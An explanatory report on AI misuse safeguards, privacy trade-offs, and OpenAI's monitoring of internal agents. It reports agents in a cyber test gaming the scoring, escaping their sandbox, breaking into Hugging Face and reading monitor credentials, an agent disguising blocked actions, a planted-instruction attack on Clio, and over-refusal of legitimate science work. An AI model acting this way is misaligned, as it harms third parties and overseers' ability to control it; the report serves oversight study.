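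The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers used one classifier for requests and another for answers. It reduced the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to get a model past its safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But it added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 customer conversations, or about 19 conversations.

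The classifier that checked answers did not have access to the requests, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with a single *exchange classifier* that checks the answer alongside the request. Testers whom Anthropic invited to attack the system found less than half as many serious bypasses per attempt, but the new classifier needed 50% more computation than the old pair.

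To reduce the compute needed, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It was about a third of the size, read every exchange and passed on about 10% of them. It could be set to flag exchanges more readily, because a flag led to a second check instead of a refusal. If running the main classifier on everything takes 1 unit of compute, the two stages together take about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The small classifier accounts for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from a first stage that used less compute.

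### Reusing the model's activations

The researchers replaced the small classifier with an activation probe, which uses numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. At each token, the probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(W·a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations from all the model's layers, *W* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's Gemma 3 models to illustrate how much less compute a probe needs. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version takes about 377,000 FLOP per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier takes about 8 billion, more than 20,000 times as much.

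Training the probe is harder than running it. The probe must score every token, but the training labels apply only to whole exchanges. If an answer becomes harmful in its tenth sentence, simple training would also teach the probe to flag the nine harmless sentences before it. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so harmless openings counted for very little. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not end an answer.

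On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku classifier, and blocking depends on a weighted average of their scores.

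The table compares the four designs. A bypass counts as serious if it drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computation (first version = 100) | Serious bypasses per million attempts | Customer requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
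| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design needs 3.5% as much computation as the first. The first added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, so the final one adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's own estimate of roughly 1%.

There is weaker evidence that the new design is also harder to bypass. Testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious bypass. At the previous design's rate they would have found about two, so the difference could easily be due to chance. No tester found a *universal jailbreak*, a single technique that works on most or all of the test questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme had found universal jailbreaks against the previous design, though this took substantial effort.

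When Cunningham and colleagues measured the two designs together, the new one refused about a third fewer requests than the old one, 0.05% compared with 0.073%. Anthropic's figure of an 87% fall uses an earlier measurement of the old design, 0.38%. The 0.05% comes from real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the month ending on 1 January 2026. It includes refusals of any dangerous requests, so it is an upper limit on wrongful refusals in that month. At that rate, a service with 10 million requests a day would wrongly refuse up to 5,000 of them.

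Attackers also keep looking for new techniques. Anthropic launched a much more capable model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, after more than 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme found no universal jailbreak. The US government then imposed export controls because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic later restored access with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*.

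### Reviewing conversations and accounts

A live classifier has to decide while the customer waits. In 2025 Anthropic was already running more powerful classifiers afterwards to find jailbreaks that the live ones might have missed. It has since added *self-assessment*, in which Claude judges the safety of the conversation after each response. The assessment covers whether the request might be harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and needs to write only a few more words.

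Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages leave out any harm that both methods missed. A model that has been tricked into helping may also assess the conversation poorly, so the method is safest as an addition to other checks, which is how Anthropic uses it. Since June 2026, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that the other methods had not identified.

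A 1% false-positive rate across millions of conversations produces more false flags than people could read, but an account's history can help sort them. A single question about a software flaw is weak evidence of misuse compared with weeks of attempts to turn flaws into working attacks.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model OpenAI released in September 2026, describes this kind of review. When an account passes a set risk level, automated systems examine it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then add monitoring, block a wider range of requests, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account.

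Many people reach a model through another company's app, so thousands of users may share one account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests so that it can block one person without shutting down the whole app. OpenAI warns developers that blocked users may open new accounts and that it cannot currently unblock an identifier. The app's owner is responsible for keeping blocked users out, and an organisation with repeated violations can lose access altogether.

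### What OpenAI runs on Astra

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI checks all conversations with it in two stages. The first checks only whether the subject is sensitive, such as biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a second model trained to reason about safety identifies the kind of threat, if any, that the answer poses and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's first stage already looks for harm, rather than just a sensitive subject.

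For riskier uses, OpenAI also reads Astra's activations while the model writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while another check determines whether to block the answer or let it continue.

A separate monitor looks for actions that the user did not ask for, such as deleting files or transferring private data. OpenAI first built it for its own agents and now applies it to outside customers' use of Astra with tools. It reads the chain of thought as well as the actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Because it runs alongside the agent, damage can occur before it does so. It does not cover one of OpenAI's developer interfaces, and on some requests through another it can raise an alert but not pause the work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the amount of computing required only as "significant".

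The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These were test questions, so the figures don't measure how often Astra refuses requests from ordinary customers.

Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other partners on a scale to rate the severity of jailbreaks. The scale covers how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. A common scale would help companies and governments agree on which jailbreaks justify an emergency response.

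### Harmless work that gets blocked

The number of wrongful refusals depends heavily on which requests a provider's classifiers are meant to catch. The 0.05% above came from classifiers aimed at weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover far more. At launch they flagged most requests about biology and chemistry, a wide range of cybersecurity work, and suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. It says this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the two percentages are not directly comparable, but the broader classifiers clearly affect many more people.

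For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. It aims to block the worst, such as writing ransomware, and to allow plainly defensive work, such as fixing known flaws. The other two groups are high-risk and low-risk "dual use" requests, which can serve attackers or defenders. Fable 5 blocks the high-risk group, which includes penetration testing, where a company pays testers to break into its systems to find weaknesses. It also blocks a large fraction of the low-risk group as a "safety margin". Adjusting the classifier cannot fully separate legal requests from criminal ones, because the same request may be either, depending on who sends it and whether the target's owner has agreed.

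The safeguards affected scientists most. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% with its safeguards on. In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. This mostly benefited everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that the model was still not usable for professional biology research. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, and that a single case of misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

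OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly warns customers that the safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, a user may be able to review a paused action and continue, but a task running through the API stops.

These users at least know that something has happened, but at Fable 5's launch Anthropic also planned to weaken some answers about AI development without telling the user. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics told Fortune (2026) that the plan broke a basic expectation of any tool. Someone who receives a secretly weakened answer has no reason to appeal or try another model, and may rely on the result.

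### Vetted access for professionals

Providers deal with wrongful blocking mainly by checking who the user is. Anthropic offers selected cyber defenders and operators of important infrastructure Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic also limited its successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A separate verification programme gives life scientists models with looser biology safeguards.

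OpenAI reports that, with its standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that involved writing a sample exploit to prove that a software flaw was real. For users vetted and approved for a programme called Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. On simulated attacks of the kind that security teams run against their own systems, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even for these users, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a wider set of advanced cyber requests.

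Vetting also creates new targets, since an attacker who takes over an approved account gets its privileges. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for. It still monitors approved users, and it requires individuals to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. Vetting probably suits large institutions better than independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove their work is legitimate.

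### Misuse spread over many accounts

OpenAI acknowledges that someone can split a harmful task into steps that are each allowed and spread them across several sessions, accounts and products. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time may flag none of them. Pramod and colleagues tested decomposition attacks, which split tasks in the same way, but their monitors could read the whole conversation. A real provider first has to work out which conversations belong together.

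OpenAI gives its monitors more context on accounts it already considers high-risk, but this does little about accounts that have not yet attracted attention. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that run across many requests, which reduces customers' privacy. Both approaches work best when someone uses only one company's models. If someone splits the work between two providers' models, neither provider has the full record unless they share information.

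Companies also have to know which patterns to look for. Ziosi and colleagues note that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

### Models with public weights

These checks all run on the provider's computers, so they don't cover copies of a public-weight model that other people run. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove it. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can screen requests itself, but its customers can move to a host that doesn't.

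The developer therefore has to act before release, for example by testing for dangerous abilities and leaving hazardous material out of the training data. If it finds a problem later, it cannot recall the copies that people already have.

Public weights also make screening less useful for closed models. Anthropic's severity scale measures a jailbreak against the tools attackers already have. One of its examples is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been rated severe. Today it would be rated zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Similarly, once an open-weight model can perform a dangerous task, blocking that task on a closed model gives much less protection.

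Screening a closed model can therefore delay misuse until open-weight models catch up. This is one reason Fable 5's classifiers look for *distillation*, in which someone collects a model's answers on a large scale to train a competing model. Anthropic fears that developers could use distillation to build a near-frontier model and release it without safeguards.

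## What monitoring costs users in privacy

The stored traffic and account histories that help providers find misuse also contain private information. Users ask AI models about illnesses, debts and divorces, and employees paste in confidential code. A provider can reduce the exposure by analyzing conversations in aggregate without anyone reading them, or by deleting individual conversations sooner, but both make some kinds of misuse harder to find.

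The best-documented example of the first approach is Clio, which Anthropic built to learn how people use Claude and later renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described its design and tests in *Clio*.

### How Clio works

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, often hundreds of thousands. A small model, instructed to leave out private details, reads each one and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Ordinary code adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.

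Another program converts each summary into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups, where k may be in the thousands. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Because Clio compares meanings, it can group requests that share no wording.

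A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description, again without identifying details. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 (identifies a person or a very small group) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes those that score too low. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

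Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, including $45 for the first reading. At that price, processing 10 million conversations a day would cost about $4,900 a day. The estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens, so long agent sessions would cost more.

### Tests of Clio's accuracy and privacy

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers used Claude to write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio matched 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it matched 84%. The researchers think Claude's tendency to avoid writing realistic harmful examples explains part of the drop. Staff also checked Clio's summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% of them accurate. The figure was 98% for conversations that Anthropic's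 safety systems had flagged.

Clio's descriptions of conversations can still exaggerate harm. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the model is instructed to favour naming harmful behaviour clearly. If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong in all of them. These errors are hard to catch because the analyst cannot read the conversations.

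Tamkin and colleagues had a model check for private information in 5,000 real conversations, the summaries made from them, and the final descriptions of groups of conversations. The model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. It had earlier judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. The experiment measured only accidental leaks, since nobody was trying to extract private information.

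*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack for extracting a user's private information from Clio, which groups similar conversations and summarises each group. Suppose an attacker knows a target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the diagnosis. The attacker writes a conversation that mentions these details, so that Clio will group it with the target's, and includes a hidden instruction for the summarising model to reveal the diagnosis. If Clio discards groups of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 copies. The group then survives only if the target's conversation joins it, so a rule meant to protect privacy also lets the attacker infer that the target's conversation is there.

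On a local copy of Clio with artificial medical conversations, the attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its answers were almost always right. The model that checks descriptions for privacy missed major leaks.

Anthropic, which was by then sharing Clio's results with outside researchers, considers such an attack possible but impractical. It gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the group descriptions, and they could not. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. They add that outside researchers, or people those researchers know, could have both the motive for an attack and the details of the study needed to carry it out.

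Random sampling is probably the best defence here. If Anthropic samples one conversation in a thousand, the attacker has to plant about 49,000 copies to get 49 into the study, and the target's conversation still has only a one in a thousand chance of being included. This protection weakens as the sample grows. Other systems use *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the published result. Tamkin and colleagues found this difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions.

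### What patterns reveal and what they miss

Clio can find misuse that nobody thought to look for. In one case it found many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but together they revealed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Clio also helped find people reselling access to Claude. Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections.

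Clio can also reveal mistakes in the classifiers that screen individual requests. Tamkin and colleagues looked for groups of conversations that a classifier flagged often but a second model rated harmless. These included job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

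But Clio cannot stop one dangerous person, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. It analyzes a sample of conversations, which may not include that person's. If the sample does include them, Clio may discard them because their group is too small, or put them in a large harmless group. Someone planning a shooting through invented scenes could be grouped with thousands of thriller writers. Clio also analyzes conversations only after they have happened, and Anthropic does not ban accounts on its results alone.

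Anthropic has to remove some of Clio's privacy protections to act against individuals. When it uses Clio for safety investigations, it keeps the small groups, skips the final privacy check and can link results to accounts. Only a small number of authorised staff can see these results, and some of them may read the flagged conversations. Clio's strongest privacy results therefore apply to research on how people use Claude, not to these investigations.

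### How long providers keep conversations

To monitor individuals, the provider must keep their conversations and sometimes have people read them. Many users may not expect this. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

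The table summarises the main retention terms. The Anthropic rows are based on the company's consumer retention policy and *Covered Models* page, and the OpenAI API row is based on OpenAI's API data guide, all as of late 2026. The ChatGPT and Google rows give the terms in 2025.

| Service | Usual storage | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, personal accounts | 30 days, or five years if the user allows training on the data | up to 2 years for flagged conversations and 7 years for their safety scores |
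| Claude's most capable models, business customers | at least 30 days | longer for safety investigations; temporary zero retention for some customers |
| OpenAI API | up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | zero retention for approved customers |
| ChatGPT, personal accounts | until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | longer for legal or security reasons |
| Google's Gemini app | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with history turned off | up to 3 years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
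| Google's Gemini API | 55 days for abuse monitoring | some cloud customers can opt out |

When monitoring flags a conversation, the company may keep it much longer. For a Claude user who has refused to let their conversations be used for training, a mistaken flag can extend the retention period from 30 days to two years.

### Contracts under which the provider stores nothing

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let another company keep their clients' information. Many negotiate *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards each request and its answer after processing. Classifiers still check every exchange as it happens, but the provider cannot compare today's requests with last week's, or search old traffic when it discovers a new method of attack. The provider also has a harder time noticing when someone is using a customer's stolen password, because it has no record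 of how the customer normally behaves.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that zero retention was too risky for its most capable models and required customers to accept 30 days of data storage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reported that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Many regulated companies found the models hard to use on those terms. Anthropic has since temporarily allowed some of them to use its Fable models with zero retention while it introduces a replacement.

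Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for serious misuse across a period of traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that they also have to staff the alert queue.

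OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Its earlier checks for zero-retention customers judged each exchange separately. The new system also looks for patterns across related exchanges, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can choose to share the conversation with OpenAI, for example to appeal.

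These designs restore much of the detection that zero retention removes, but the provider's staff can no longer read the evidence. Anthropic's version relies heavily on the customer to respond, which works well against a thief or a rogue employee but badly if the customer's own managers are responsible. OpenAI can act on its own, but it has so little information that it may struggle to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

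Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them, because US law requires providers to report such material. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, and in some cases to have people read conversations that its classifiers flag.

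### The order to keep deleted chats

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 for training on its articles without permission. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers suing OpenAI wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their work, and feared that users who had prompted it to do so would delete their chats.

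OpenAI objected that the order broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order covered deleted chats from personal accounts and most API traffic, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with zero retention. The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI still had to hold what it had already saved.

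The publishers then asked for 120 million of the chats themselves and settled for 20 million, according to Sizov (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. OpenAI handed over that sample in December 2025, with so much text removed that the court reportedly called it unusable. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them. In early November they were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

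The case showed that a 30-day retention limit protects users only while no court orders otherwise. The same is true of limits on how long a company keeps logs for safety monitoring. Zero retention protects users better because it leaves much less data that a court could order the company to preserve.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

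O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed in a letter to Canada's minister for AI that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and that staff had then reviewed it. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" of violence, which was OpenAI's standard for telling the police. The Peak, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that several employees had urged senior leaders to alert the authorities.

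Van Rootselaar got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. OpenAI already had a system for recognising banned users who return, and O'Leary promised to improve it. Better detection also reduces privacy, because the company has to keep enough information about banned users to recognise them.

OpenAI had relaxed its standard for contacting police some months before the letter. Reviewers no longer need to see a target, a method and a time in the conversation, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. But OpenAI did not report it until after the shooting, so the new standard had evidently not led it to reopen the case. In March chief executive Sam Altman agreed to a review of earlier flagged cases, according to The Daily Perspective's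 *OpenAI Faces Pressure After Canadian Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI also promised Canadian police a direct contact and agreed to periodically reassess how readily its automated systems flag violence. The company made these commitments after Canada's government threatened legislation, The Logic reported. In October, The Canadian Press (2026) reported that British Columbia's privacy commissioner had ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting and that the company had challenged the order.

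### Should providers report more people to the police?

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that Canadian and US privacy laws allow, but do not require, companies to give officials personal information in an emergency. Companies therefore largely set their own standards for reporting violent threats.

The main argument for reporting more conversations to police is that a provider may have the only early warning of an attack. The provider usually knows little else about the user, but police may know about weapons, earlier threats or worried relatives. A conversation that looks ambiguous to the provider could be alarming alongside those records. If providers report only when they have clear evidence of an imminent attack, many such conversations won't reach the people best able to judge them.

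However, Tumbler Ridge is a case chosen with hindsight. Many people write about violence and never hurt anyone. To judge OpenAI's new standard, outsiders would need to know how many similar accounts the company had banned and how many of their owners went on to commit violence. Because attacks are so rare, even an accurate system would mostly report harmless people. A police visit can be frightening or dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

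Supporters of wider reporting can reply that trained people should review every case first, and that police can begin with a phone call or a welfare check. These steps would remove obvious mistakes, such as the Dungeons & Dragons characters, but fiction would still be hard to judge. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) describes a Mother Jones article, which did not describe its sources, alleging that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to present violent scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards. Ignoring anything presented as fiction would give attackers an easy way to avoid reviewers, but taking it seriously could put novelists under suspicion.

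Wider reporting could also discourage people from speaking freely. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. People with violent thoughts might similarly stop discussing them with a chatbot, which then couldn't calm them or direct them to help. But therapists in many places must also act on serious threats, and people still see therapists. That comparison is strongest if the provider publishes a narrow standard, so that users know what it will report.

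Governments could also use the same system to look for critics or for people seeking an illegal abortion. OpenAI already gives governments user data in response to valid legal demands, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). A duty to report would regularly send governments more information without a court's advance approval, and a later government could widen the list of subjects that must be reported.

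US law on child sexual abuse material offers a possible limit. It requires providers to report apparent cases they become aware of, but not to search for them. A similar rule for violent threats would keep the government from deciding what companies look for. But it would also give companies a reason to look less, since they would have to report only what they found. The rule would do little for business traffic under Private Safety Processing, because OpenAI's staff would see only a category and a severity score. The customer would have to decide whether to call the police.

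## OpenAI's monitor for internal agents and the July 2026 incident it did not cover

An AI company's own agents can do damage that a customer's agents cannot, because they have fewer restrictions and may have access to model weights and training systems. They could copy the weights or weaken the safeguards on future models. OpenAI's coding agents can also read the code and documentation behind some of the company's safeguards, and in some cases try to change them, according to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026). In March 2026, OpenAI described the monitor it had built to watch these agents.

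### The March 2026 monitor

The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, and covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. It read the full record of each session: the employee's messages, the agent's standing instructions, its chain of thought, its commands and their results. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it classified any suspicious behaviour by category and severity and sent serious cases to staff.

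In five months the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly works toward goals of its own. About 1,000 sessions, or six to seven a day, reached the moderate level. OpenAI's testers had deliberately provoked many of these.

The monitor mostly found excessive persistence. After getting an "Access is denied" error, one agent tried to disguise what it was doing and to split the work into steps that would each look harmless. It eventually switched to a permitted method. OpenAI discovered that its instructions had encouraged this behaviour, and rewriting them made such cases rarer but did not end them. OpenAI saw no sign that the agents were pursuing any goal beyond finishing their tasks.

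There is less evidence about what the monitor missed. It flagged every session that employees had reported separately, but employees can report only what they notice, so this is weak evidence that the monitor catches well-hidden misbehaviour. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes. OpenAI acknowledged that this test was easier than real use in several ways, and that it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

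The monitor read everything employees typed to their coding agents, but people saw only the sessions it flagged. As long as flags are rare, colleagues read very little of each other's work. The company still has to protect the logs, which contain its code, its agents' reasoning and employees' messages.

The monitor reviewed sessions only after they ended, though OpenAI hoped to shorten this delay and eventually check some actions before they ran. The delay matters most for agents that work for days at a time, as many did in July.

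### How the agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that block cyberattacks to see what the models could do without them.

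Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They set up an unauthorised message board on a shared internal system, got past the restrictions on internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

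METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass.

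The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They later broke into part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

### Who noticed what, and when

The table follows OpenAI's account of how the two companies discovered the activity.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What happened next |
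|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alerts did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged an agent scanning the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
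| 5 July | An alert followed the crash of a shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI noticed nothing while its agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the attackers' access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
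| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*, which cited Reuters.

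OpenAI's security tools raised alarms before the attack. These tools monitor networks and accounts rather than an agent's reasoning, and in a test of hacking skills, scanning a network may have looked like part of the exercise. But the responders on 27 June also found the message board, which agents working on separate tasks should not have had. This was the second time staff had seen unauthorised messages. The leaders who managed the response on 5 July still didn't understand what those messages meant, so OpenAI repaired the damaged service and restarted the tests, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July.

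The slow response on 19 July gave agents time to read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems between the alert and the first attempts to stop the tests. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder that can switch off a monitor's sensors or feed them false data may be able to hide its later actions, although OpenAI did not report that the agents used the credentials this way.

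### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on these tests. An OpenAI employee told Booth (*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026) that the company closely monitors agents on Codex, its coding platform, but runs tests on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. OpenAI later confirmed that its monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work.

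The 99.9% figure from March was therefore compatible with no monitoring of reasoning at all on some of OpenAI's most dangerous work. Including the tests would hardly have lowered the figure. If the monitor had read 99.9% of 30 million coding sessions, adding 50,000 unread test runs to the total would have reduced coverage only to about 99.7%. Counting words instead of sessions would give the tests more weight, because many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, but the average would still not show where the gap was.

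A more useful measure would give the monitoring coverage for every kind of work in which a capable model can run commands. Cybersecurity tests would have stood out because they used capable models without blocking safeguards and had 0% coverage by reasoning monitors.

OpenAI had relied on the sandbox to contain the agents in these tests, which its monitor did not cover. Privacy does not explain the lack of monitoring, since the tests involved no employees' or customers' conversations. OpenAI could also have measured the models' full abilities with a monitor running, because a monitor that only reads the record and alerts staff would not have changed what the agents could do, whereas a safeguard that blocks attacks would have spoiled the measurement.

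Even coverage of coding may have been lower than the March figure. In August OpenAI wrote that, before the incident, it had monitored "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use. OpenAI may have been counting different things, because the March figure applied to standard internal deployments. Without a common definition, outsiders cannot tell whether coverage fell or OpenAI described it more carefully in August.

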